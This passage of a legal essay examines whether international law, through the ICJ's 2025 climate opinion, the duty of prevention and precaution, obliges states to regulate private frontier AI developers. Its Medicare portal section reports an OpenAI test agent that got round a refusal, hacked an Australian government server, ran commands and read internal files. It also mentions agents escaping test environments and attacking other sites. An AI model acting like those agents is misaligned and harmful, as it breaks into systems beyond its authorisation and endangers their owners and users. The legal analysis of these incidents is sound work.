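The 2025 climate opinion is the best available test of the three readings, because the Court had to say where states' climate duties come from. The General Assembly requested the opinion in resolution 77/276 of March 2023, which 132 states co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. It asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow when a state breaches them and causes significant harm. It also asked the Court to have particular regard to a list of treaties, rights and rules, which included due diligence and the principle of prevention but not common concern.

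The fourteen judges who sat in the case delivered their opinion on 23 July 2025, after ten days of hearings in December 2024. Their conclusions were unanimous, though some judges added separate opinions or declarations. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the text that the secretary-general sent to the Assembly. An advisory opinion does not bind any state, including those that requested it, but it carries weight because the Court is an authority on what binding treaties and custom require.

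In an opinion article, *The ICJ Gives ‘Common Concern’ Principle Legal Teeth*, the lawyer Ye-Eun Uhm (2025) counts eleven uses of "common concern" in the Court's opinion. Seven are in the first 313 paragraphs, which run from the background almost to the end of the discussion of customary law. Any others are in the later parts, on further treaties, the law of the sea, human rights and the consequences of a breach.

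Paragraph 58 merely recounts the Assembly's 1988 resolution.

Paragraph 95 is one of the two on which Uhm relies most. In it, the Court considered how broadly to read the Assembly's question and concluded that its inquiry should cover private actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control as well as states. It had already justified a broad scope by the wording of the question and the scientific definitions of climate, and it added that this breadth was "particularly apt" for a problem that the Assembly had called a common concern. Uhm is right that the phrase appears there alongside a reference to private actors, but the requirement to regulate private operators comes in paragraph 282, as part of due diligence, with no mention of common concern.

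In paragraphs 115 and 126, the Court uses the phrase for a category of problem. It notes that UN members must follow the Charter's principles, including good faith, when they address "problems of common concern, such as climate change". It then describes protection of the ozone layer as another such issue, although the ozone treaties do not use the phrase. The judges evidently thought that a problem could belong to the category without a treaty saying so. This slightly helps the case for adding frontier AI, but it also suggests that the judges were using the words in an ordinary descriptive sense.

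Paragraph 155 quotes the preamble to the Paris Agreement, in which the parties say that because climate change is a common concern, they should consider their obligations on matters such as fairness between generations. The preamble uses the word "should" and refers to obligations the parties already have.

The phrase matters most in paragraph 285. The Court says that states need to cooperate on technical knowledge and share it, and that this reflects both the scientific complexity of climate change and "its status as an issue ...". The label is therefore part of the Court's reason for including knowledge-sharing in due diligence.

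In paragraph 308, the other passage that Uhm stresses, the Court first states that climate change is a common concern, then in a second sentence calls cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". It does not connect the two sentences with "therefore". They close a discussion that begins by recalling that the duty to cooperate is customary.

### Whether the label now has "legal teeth"

Uhm argues that the phrase was "diplomatic wallpaper" until the Court's opinion affirmed it as a legal principle with concrete implications and tied it directly to the duty to cooperate. If she is right, the maximal reading would have the support of the UN's principal court.

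The sources the Court relied on suggest that neither duty depends on the common concern label. It based the customary duty to cooperate on the UN Charter, a 1970 Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, the Stockholm and Rio declarations on the environment, and related state practice. It based the duty of prevention on its own earlier decisions. Some governments had argued that this duty covers only direct harm from one state to another and so does not reach climate change, to which every state contributes. An obvious reply was that climate change is a common concern, but the Court instead cited its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which it had said that states must also respect the environment of areas beyond national control.

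The Court also listed the principles that guide the interpretation of climate law: sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities, equity, equity between generations, and precaution. It considered "polluter pays" and declined to include it. Common concern is not on the list, nor is it among the principles the Court says participants proposed. Even the listed principles have a limited role. The Court says that common but differentiated responsibilities, for example, affects how to interpret treaties and determine custom but does not establish new obligations. Common concern, which the Court did not list, is therefore unlikely to create a duty.

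Without the seven uses of the label, the history in paragraph 58 would lose a detail and the need to share knowledge would lose one of its two stated reasons. The other reason would remain, along with the customary duty to cooperate. The inquiry would be just as broad, the Charter and the ozone treaties would still apply, fairness between generations would still rest on an article of the UNFCCC, and the duty in paragraph 308 would stand.

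Uhm could reply that the Court used the idea of common concern without using the phrase. In the United Nations text, the Court traces the duty to cooperate partly to "shared interests" in the environment and bases it on recognition that states are interdependent. That is close to what common concern means, and it is the best argument for her view. But an idea that explains why one rule exists does not create a rule everywhere it applies. States are interdependent in monetary policy too, and no court has found that custom obliges them to coordinate interest rates. Interdependence became law for the environment through a long series of instruments and practice, which the Court cited.

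The claim that the Court gave the phrase new force also faces a difficulty. When one participant worried that the judges might legislate, the Court answered that it states existing law and "does not legislate". It accepts that stating the law can involve specifying its scope, and paragraph 285 is a modest example.

Uhm is right that cooperation on climate change is a legal duty and that lawyers now have a stronger text to cite, including in national courts. But the duty's legal force comes from custom and the treaties. The interpretive reading fits these paragraphs best, though the label has only a small influence on interpretation. The Court did not reject the maximal reading, and it said that its list of applicable law left room for other rules. But nothing in paragraph 308 makes Ahmad and Bogdanova's concession out of date, even though they made it before the Court delivered the opinion.

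### Who may complain of a breach

States ordinarily bring claims for their own injuries. Erga omnes obligations are an exception, because states owe them to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice introduced the idea in the *Barcelona Traction* case in 1970, and its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. If a government commits genocide against its own people, other states can object in law even if they have suffered no damage.

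The Court found in 2025 that states' obligations to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions are erga omnes. States that have not suffered particular harm can therefore hold others to those obligations, but not on the same terms as states that have. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an uninjured state may demand that the breach stop and that the offender guarantee not to repeat it. It may also seek reparation on behalf of the victims, but not compensation for itself.

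A common concern is a problem that states recognise as shared, while an erga omnes obligation is a duty owed to the international community as a whole. The two overlap, but states can recognise a common concern before any state has a duty to address it. Once a duty exists, that recognition is useful evidence that its performance matters to every state and not just to a neighbour. Calling frontier AI risk a common concern could therefore help turn an ordinary duty into one that any state may invoke, but it could not create the duty.

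The label also could not give a court jurisdiction. In 2022 the International Court of Justice allowed The Gambia to proceed against Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury. The Court had jurisdiction because both states were parties to the Genocide Convention, which lets it hear disputes under the treaty. In its 1995 *East Timor* judgment, the Court held that a state must consent to be judged even when the right at issue is erga omnes. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a case against either over a frontier model would require its consent or a treaty clause that covers the dispute. Without a court, a state with standing could still make a formal legal demand, which is more than a diplomatic protest but much less than a judgment.

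### Frontier AI with and without the label

Frontier AI has no treaty or case law comparable to the three dedicated treaties and long line of environmental decisions that apply to climate change. On the interpretive reading, this is a serious limitation, because the label can strengthen only existing law. The table compares the existing legal basis on five points with what recognition as a common concern would add.

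| Point | Legal basis without the label | What the label would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The more detailed standard of due diligence comes largely from environmental cases. | A reason to apply a demanding standard to AI dangers that reach every state. No new duty. |
| Cooperation | The UN Charter commits members to cooperate in general terms. The customary duty that the Court confirmed in 2025 concerns the environment. | An argument for a similar duty on AI, which states would still have to accept through treaty or practice. |
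| Differentiated burdens | Due diligence already demands more of states with greater capabilities. Burdens based on past contribution come from environmental law. | Support for the idea that the responsibility is common. No formula for dividing it. |
| Third-state standing | An injured state may complain. An uninjured one needs an erga omnes obligation, and no international court has found one specific to AI. | Evidence that a duty protects an interest of all states. The duty and a court with jurisdiction must come from elsewhere. |
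| "Internal affairs" objection | The objection fails where the host state has an international duty on the matter. Other states may also criticise it freely if they do not coerce it. | An answer that is available before anyone has proved a specific duty. |

How much the label adds on prevention largely depends on whether the existing rule extends beyond pollution. The Court's 2025 findings concern harm to the environment, which differs from the harm caused by an engineered pandemic or an attack on hospital computers. But the rule has an older and broader source. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had not warned shipping. The case did not involve environmental damage. A host state that knew a model on its territory posed a comparable danger to other states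 would face a plausible claim under that rule, whether or not the Assembly had called the danger a common concern.

The label would make a bigger difference to cooperation, because there is less existing law on cooperation outside the environmental field. Its effect would still depend on what governments did afterwards. A resolution that called AI-enabled pandemics a common concern would not immediately oblige a host state to share test results. If states then began to notify one another of dangerous findings and cited the resolution as their reason, a later court would have a basis for finding a duty.

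The clearest gain is in the last row. Governments often say that how they regulate their companies is an internal affair, and the UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. But in a 1923 opinion on French nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the Court's predecessor held that whether a matter belongs solely to one state depends on the development of international relations. Recognising frontier AI risk as a common concern would be such a development. A host state could then still argue that its safety rules were adequate or that a request for information was unreasonable, but it would find it hard to argue that the subject was a purely domestic matter.

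This would be a permission in the sense set out above, and a limited one. States can already criticise each other's AI policies, and several did so at the Security Council in September 2026. The label would give them a settled answer to the objection that they have no right to be involved. This would help small states most, since powerful states rarely wait for permission. Cottier, Ahmad and Bogdanova would also permit unilateral trade measures, within the limits of trade law.

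The label by itself would impose no duty, but the history of the climate regime may still make host states wary of it. The 1988 resolution was not binding, but within nine years governments had adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for 37 states and the European Union. In 2025 the Court held that states do not have full discretion over their climate plans. The phrase did not cause these developments, but a legal adviser in Washington or Beijing would know that they followed it.

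## State due diligence over private AI developers

The common concern label imposes no duty by itself, so a state that wanted to hold the United States or China to account for a dangerous model would have to rely on existing law, chiefly the duty of prevention. Courts and arbitrators have developed that duty for more than eighty years, mostly in pollution disputes, and they applied it to a private company's conduct in the first of those disputes.

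### Whose conduct counts

Under international law, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, which includes what its ministries, courts, police and provincial governments do but generally not what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow a few exceptions. A company's conduct becomes the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers granted by law, if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted it as its own. Registering a company, taxing it or buying its products is not enough. If a state's intelligence agency sent a company's AI agent into a foreign ministry's network, the state would have committed the intrusion, but not if the agent got in while the company was testing it for its own purposes.

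The state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for doing nothing to protect the embassy. It did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, because there was no proof that the militants were acting for the state. The Court treated the occupation as an act of the state only once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to prolong it.

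The Court reasoned similarly in its 2025 climate opinion. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. The Court replied that those emissions need not be attributed to the state, because due diligence includes regulating private actors and the wrongful act is the state's own failure to do so. By the same reasoning, a state injured by an American AI model would not have to show that the US government was involved in what the model did, only that it had not taken the care that a government in its position should have taken. A government that regulated carefully would not have breached the duty, even if one of its companies caused harm.

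### From a smelter to the seabed

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for a private company's fumes, on the principle that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in such a way that fumes injure another state. The word "permit" extends the principle to private activity. The tribunal limited the principle to cases of serious consequence, with clear and convincing evidence of injury. It also defined what care required in practice by limiting the smelter's sulphur emissions and requiring instruments to record them. The award is a weaker precedent against an unwilling host state than its reputation suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the earlier damage.

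In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines. Under the rule in that case, a state is responsible only if it "knowingly" lets others misuse its territory. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the minefield merely because it controlled the waters. It inferred knowledge from the evidence, notably that Albania kept a close watch on the strait and that lookouts on the shore would have seen the minelaying. An AI company's experiments are not visible to officials in this way, so an injured state would find it harder to prove that the government knew.

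The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 was a dispute over factories on the Uruguayan side of a river that forms the border with Argentina. The Court confirmed that the duty of prevention is part of customary law and that a state must use all the means at its disposal to fulfil it. The state must pass rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. If an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, the state must first ensure that its environmental impact is assessed. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by authorising the works before informing the joint river commission, but rejected Argentina's substantive claims because Argentina could not prove harmful pollution. It treated the finding of a breach as sufficient redress and declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already running.

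The closest model for AI may be the 2011 opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under the law of the sea, a company may explore the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small island state that wanted to sponsor a company, worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage and could not pay for it. The Chamber answered that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply, but does not guarantee that it will. A contract with the company is not enough, and the state also needs laws, administrative measures and enforcement. If it has them and the company causes damage anyway, the state is not liable. The sponsoring state's duty comes from a treaty, and no treaty makes states sponsor AI developers. But in both cases, a private company does something new and hazardous under one government's authority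 while others bear part of the risk.

In 2025 the Court drew these cases together and held that due diligence requires a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. It also held that the duty applies even when many states contribute to a harm and each one's share is hard to determine. An AI incident will often be simpler, because investigators can usually trace a model to one developer and one host state.

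### What sets the standard

How much care a state must take depends on the circumstances. The Court said that this is an objective question, so a government's sincere belief that it has done enough is not enough. The main considerations are the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, which the Court treats together, so the state must do more as they increase. A small chance of a pandemic may therefore require more care than a near-certainty of minor fraud. States must also take precautions when the science is uncertain, and this duty is hardest to apply when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

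The duty covers only foreseeable risks, but a state cannot escape it by avoiding the facts. According to the Court, due diligence requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A government that never asked its AI companies for their test results could hardly plead ignorance. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, which *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) applies to AI, states should also keep up with technological change.

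The standard of due diligence also becomes stricter as knowledge improves. For climate change, the Court could point to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. No source on AI has comparable authority. The UN's scientific panel on AI is new, and the companies that tested for dangerous capabilities hold much of the evidence about them.

The Court also expects more of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions. A state that lacks the means to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to act, but the United States and China could not claim to lack those means. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, though cost is a relevant factor.

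Technical norms, even non-binding ones, may also show how much diligence a state owes, since the Court mentioned recommended norms and practices among the relevant standards. A safety standard that most developers follow voluntarily could therefore become evidence of what a careful government would require. Non-binding declarations on AI could have a similar effect, which governments that signed them partly to avoid legal commitments may not have intended.

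### Whether the duty reaches beyond the environment

Since *Corfu Channel*, the Court has developed the duty of prevention almost entirely in environmental cases, so a host state could accept everything above and still argue that the duty does not apply to software.

Coco and Dias, two international lawyers, think this misreads the law. They see due diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in many "protective" duties, rather than as a single duty, and they call these duties together a "patchwork". The patchwork includes the duties to prevent genocide and marine pollution. It also includes the duty to ensure respect for the laws of war, which they say applies in peacetime too and extends to private entities under the state's authority. On this view, a government that let a company sell an untested targeting system to an army could fall short of its duty before anyone used the system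 in a new war, although the breach would be complete only once a violation followed.

For AI in general, they rely on two duties that they regard as applying to every activity. The first is the *Corfu Channel* rule, which they read as covering private acts contrary to another state's rights if the host state knew or should have known of them. The second is the duty of prevention, which they call the no-harm principle. A risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state is enough to trigger it, even if the activity creating the risk is lawful. "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious.

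Several arguments count against the view of some lawyers that the no-harm principle covers only the environment. The early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. In 1983 the International Law Commission's special rapporteur wrote that there was "never an intention" to reduce the subject to ecological questions. States have also claimed or paid compensation for non-physical losses, such as lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of moving people. Some treaties apply the same idea to communications, including a 1936 convention that requires governments to stop broadcasts from their territory that incite war.

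This history shows that the principle was originally broader than its usual application today, but it is weaker evidence that governments accept the principle for AI. The Commission's draft articles on prevention, finished in 2001, cover only physical uses of territory that have physical effects abroad, as Coco and Dias acknowledge. The treaties can also be evidence against a broad principle, since governments that thought custom already covered broadcasting would have had less need for a convention.

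The more serious reply comes from governments, in the debate about cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of the *Corfu Channel* rule among its voluntary norms. Britain later inferred from this that no specific customary rule of due diligence yet existed for cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction that would make due diligence a general obligation. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands on the other side. Australia has taken a similar position to those three, that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it.

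The disagreement is about the burden of proof. Coco and Dias assume that obligations are neutral between technologies, so a general rule covers a new activity unless states exclude it. The United States and the United Kingdom assume that a rule covers a new activity only once states have shown that they accept it there. The Court did not settle this in its 2025 climate opinion. It traced the environmental duty back to *Corfu Channel*, which suggests that pollution is one application of a wider duty, but it was asked only about the climate.

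Whether the duty applies probably depends on the kind of harm. If a government knew that a model on its territory was helping someone build a pandemic virus and did nothing, it is hard to imagine a court excusing it because the harm was not environmental. People would fall ill and die abroad, which is physical harm on any definition. The host state's best argument would be that a criminal's decision came between the model and the victims, whereas the Trail smelter's fumes drifted across the border by themselves. The case for a duty is about as strong if an AI agent shuts down foreign hospitals or power stations. It is weakest if an agent only reads files without authorization.

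Coco and Dias also claim more than they need to. They write that because AI systems are known to fail outside the conditions they were trained for, a state may reasonably be taken to know of any harm that results from using them outside those conditions. This would make governments answerable for a very wide range of accidents, and it is hard to reconcile with how carefully the Court examined the evidence of Albania's knowledge. They also say that states are liable for any use of AI on their territory that causes significant harm abroad, which reads like a guarantee against such harm, although elsewhere they limit the duty to what is feasible.

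Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches either duty only after harm has occurred. In 2025 the Court took a broader view, saying that responsibility does not depend on damage. It gave failure to regulate emissions and failure to assess environmental impact as examples of wrongful acts. If the same approach applied to AI, other states could object to missing safeguards before harm occurred.

### The Medicare portal

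A 2026 incident in Australia provides real facts for testing the duty. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models had to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

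The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material the agent saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

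TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while searching the records of past runs for misbehaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay far too long and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

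The harm was probably not "significant", which the International Law Commission explains as having a real detrimental effect on health, industry or property. The agent saw statistics rather than medical histories, and Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the information later became public anyway. Albanese described the incident as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By comparison, thieves who broke into the insurer Medibank in 2022 obtained personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people. Australia did bear costs, since it took the portal offline and moved its data, as UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports, and it set up a task force. Those costs are more than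 detectable, but it would be hard to argue that they had a real detrimental effect of the kind the Commission describes.

Australia would do better to argue from risk, because the duty of prevention also applies when a state faces a risk of significant harm. An agent that worked around a refusal could have done the same at a hospital or a tax office, where the files are more sensitive. Australia could also rely on the *Corfu Channel* rule, which does not require the harm to be significant. It would then have to show that running commands on a government server without permission infringes its sovereignty, and states disagree about whether such intrusions do.

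None of these reports suggests that American officials knew of the intrusion in June. OpenAI did not know of it then either, and a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its government. Australia would therefore have to argue that Washington should have foreseen the danger. American officials had tested models for hacking ability, so they knew what such systems could do. They had less reason to expect that an agent would break into a foreign government's website to answer a question about medical spending. Cyprus Mail describes the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, and OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until the following month.

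No host state could now plausibly defend itself by calling a similar intrusion unforeseeable. Albanese described the incident publicly in New York in September. Within days, agents were reported to have entered American government sites as well, and he repeated his call for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026).

Washington could have required developers to confine agents under test to approved websites, monitor them while they run, and inform the owner of any system they enter within a fixed number of days. None of this needed new technology. OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing its own records, which had contained the evidence since June, so someone could have looked sooner, but the timing was up to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and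 that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Whether Washington itself would have had to warn Canberra depends on the law on notification between states.

A claim based on the June intrusion alone would therefore probably fail on both significance and knowledge. If a second, more damaging intrusion followed and the United States had still imposed no binding controls, a claim would be much stronger, provided the duty extends to AI at all.

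If the United States breached this duty, it would have to start performing it, which in practice means regulating, and might have to give assurances that the failure would not recur. It would owe reparation only for damage that the failure had caused, and the Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link. Australia would need to show that a reasonable rule would have prevented the intrusion or shortened the delay. This is easier than linking one country's emissions to one flood, because the agent's actions are on record. Australia could then claim the cost of investigating and securing the portal. Its own lapses might reduce the sum, since the portal had a serious flaw, government systems did not detect the intrusion and the warning email lay unread. The United States might also owe an acknowledgement or apology, an obligation that the apology OpenAI has already made does not discharge.

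Australia has pursued the company and changed its own plans, but these reports mention no legal claim against the United States. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans a regulator with power to fine developers, mandatory incident reporting and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. According to HeadTopics, Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Customary international law develops through states' claims and the responses to them, so Australia's choice leaves the law largely unchanged. A formal protest to Washington, even over a minor incident, would have obliged the American government to say whether it accepts any duty over private AI developers.

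### How current rules measure up

To show due diligence, a host state would need binding rules covering the activities that could cause harm abroad, and officials who check compliance. The Court and the Seabed Disputes Chamber describe these elements, but few governments have all of them for frontier AI.

The United States federal government relies mainly on cooperation. Under the executive order of June 2026, testing before release is voluntary. In September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that even a binding contract with a company does not discharge a state's duty, so a voluntary accord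 alone seems unlikely to do so. The United States could reply that international law lets it choose its means, and that arrangements companies actually follow may protect people better than a statute they resist. That argument needs evidence that the companies are following the arrangements. Federal law punishes hacking, but it targets intentional access, so it is poorly suited to a company that did not intend the intrusion.

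Several American states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have been reportable, because the law's definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has also passed a law. Under international law, the United States may count these state laws as part of its national system, but it may not use its federal structure to excuse gaps in them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes them a less secure basis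 for a defence.

The European Union's written rules come closest to the standard. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These duties apply only when a provider places a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. *Pulp Mills* also requires vigilance in enforcing rules, and the Commission has little record of enforcement yet.

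China has binding rules, but they focus mainly on the content people see. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering those services to the Chinese public. Authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. China's non-binding standards for advanced models address some of the more serious dangers, and under the Court's approach such standards also help to define what diligence requires.

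| Rules | Binding on developers? | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal measures | No | None for the testing scheme or the accord | Testing before release misses agents in internal use |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for the largest developers | Civil penalties | Narrow definition of a reportable incident |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Information demands, restrictions and fines since August 2026 | Models in purely internal use may escape |
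| China's generative AI measures | Yes, for services to the Chinese public | Suspension of services | Exempts development without a public service |

None of these governments wrote its rules mainly to protect people in other countries. This is a problem for incidents like the one in Australia, where the injured party is abroad and the home regulator has no particular reason to act, but not where the same safeguard protects everyone, as a rule against helping people make biological weapons does. All the regimes in the table would also have been hard to apply to the Medicare case because it happened during an internal test, and they focus on what companies release or on much graver harm.

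### Compute and cloud providers

Governments could also regulate the computers on which developers train and run their models. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled operations that fall short of force, proposes "infrastructure-based" diligence, which would work through the companies that rent out computing power. These companies could identify their customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in certain cases. The paper places the duty under international law on the state, not the companies. The state meets it partly by regulating them, with stricter demands where the harm is graver or more likely and where the provider has more control.

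The proposal suits the duty of prevention. It would give a government the information that matters under *Corfu Channel*, and would make it harder to argue afterwards that nobody could have known. It would also reach states that have large data centres but no frontier developer of their own. If a foreign group rented computers in such a state to run a dangerous model, the government could act even though the group was beyond its jurisdiction, and could be at fault if it knew and failed to act.

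Customer checks would not have helped Australia, however. OpenAI is a very well-known customer, and an evaluation run for research would not have looked suspicious. To spot the intrusion, the provider would have had to inspect what the agent was sending and to whom. That raises confidentiality problems, and developers would resist it. Some developers also run their own data centres, so they have no independent provider that could check them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but mainly to protect the United States from those customers. A rule designed to meet the duty of prevention would have to cover domestic customers who might harm people abroad.

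## The duty to regulate when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

The duty of prevention covers only foreseeable harm, but nobody knows how likely frontier AI is to cause human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against that risk. They are law professors in Hong Kong, and Druzin has signed a public statement warning of the risk.

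One argument for a duty to regulate has three premises. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is not zero. The precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against grave or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. The right to life obliges states to act on threats to life, even if the threats are uncertain or come from private companies. The conclusion is that states must regulate now instead of waiting for proof, but the argument leaves open what the regulation should contain.

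### How likely experts think extinction is

On this account, loss of control is most dangerous when developers have also failed to give the system goals that match what people want, because people might not get a second chance to correct it.

Druzin and colleagues conflate two surveys from 2022 when they describe the size of the risk. They write that over a third of AI researchers thought AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or more. The first claim comes from a survey that asked researchers in language processing whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. The 10 per cent figure comes from a different survey, by the research group AI Impacts.

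AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting near-term events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, gives no overall probability and describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI.

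Both sets of figures predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have shifted since. Nobody can check the figures against past cases, because humans have never gone extinct.

The premise that the risk is not zero is almost certainly true, but it gives little support for a legal duty, because the same is true of almost any disaster people can imagine. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber set a higher threshold when it said that states must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues themselves place AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute, which makes a legal duty harder to justify than it would be for a known hazard of uncertain size.

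AI probably still meets the Chamber's threshold. Many qualified researchers take the danger seriously, and agents have already escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. These incidents are some evidence that developers cannot always contain what they build, though they fall far short of showing that AI could cause extinction.

### Whether precaution binds states

Governments began to adopt the precautionary principle in the 1980s, after waiting for proof had allowed irreversible damage. During the climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, explained why small islands could not wait: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which states agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" when there is a threat of serious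 or irreversible damage.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle is binding custom. Those who think it is can point to treaties on climate, the ozone layer, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals. The Seabed Disputes Chamber also saw "a trend towards" making precaution part of customary law. But a World Trade Organization panel hearing a dispute over genetically modified products noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst accepts it as general international law, but only for the environment.

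Druzin and colleagues report these doubts in their footnotes and adopt the more favourable view in their text. They have reasonable evidence that precaution extends to public health, since trade rules let governments restrict food imports provisionally when the science is insufficient. They then apply it to AI by analogy, arguing that states developed the principle to protect human life from human inventions and that AI raises the same worry. The analogy gives states a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that they have done so.

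Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may permit regulation without requiring it. James Crawford reads it as *justifying* precautionary rules when the evidence is unclear. That reading would help a government defend its restrictions on a foreign AI model before a trade tribunal, which could accept that the government relied in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. It would not help anyone trying to force an unwilling government to regulate.

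The boldest reading of precaution reverses the burden of proof, requiring developers to show that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers hold most of the information, and would keep products off the market until their potential harms are "fully understood". They concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution that way. Nobody fully understands the effects of a new general-purpose technology before release, so requiring full understanding would amount to a ban.

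The Court took a more modest position in its 2025 climate opinion. According to the United Nations text, precaution, like the other guiding principles, is not a "standalone" obligation under the climate treaties. Precaution is part of due diligence under customary international law, so a state that disregarded plausible indications of risk would fail to exercise due diligence. The Court wrote that states "are required" to act where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, but only that they "should" not delay when the science is uncertain. It set a stringent standard for climate change partly because that risk is "indisputably established", which the risk of extinction by AI is not.

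Druzin and colleagues therefore claim more for precaution than they need to, because due diligence already prevents a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. If due diligence rests on the duty of prevention, however, it is disputed whether that duty extends beyond the environment. The right to life avoids this dispute because it protects people from threats of any kind.

### Foreseeable threats to life

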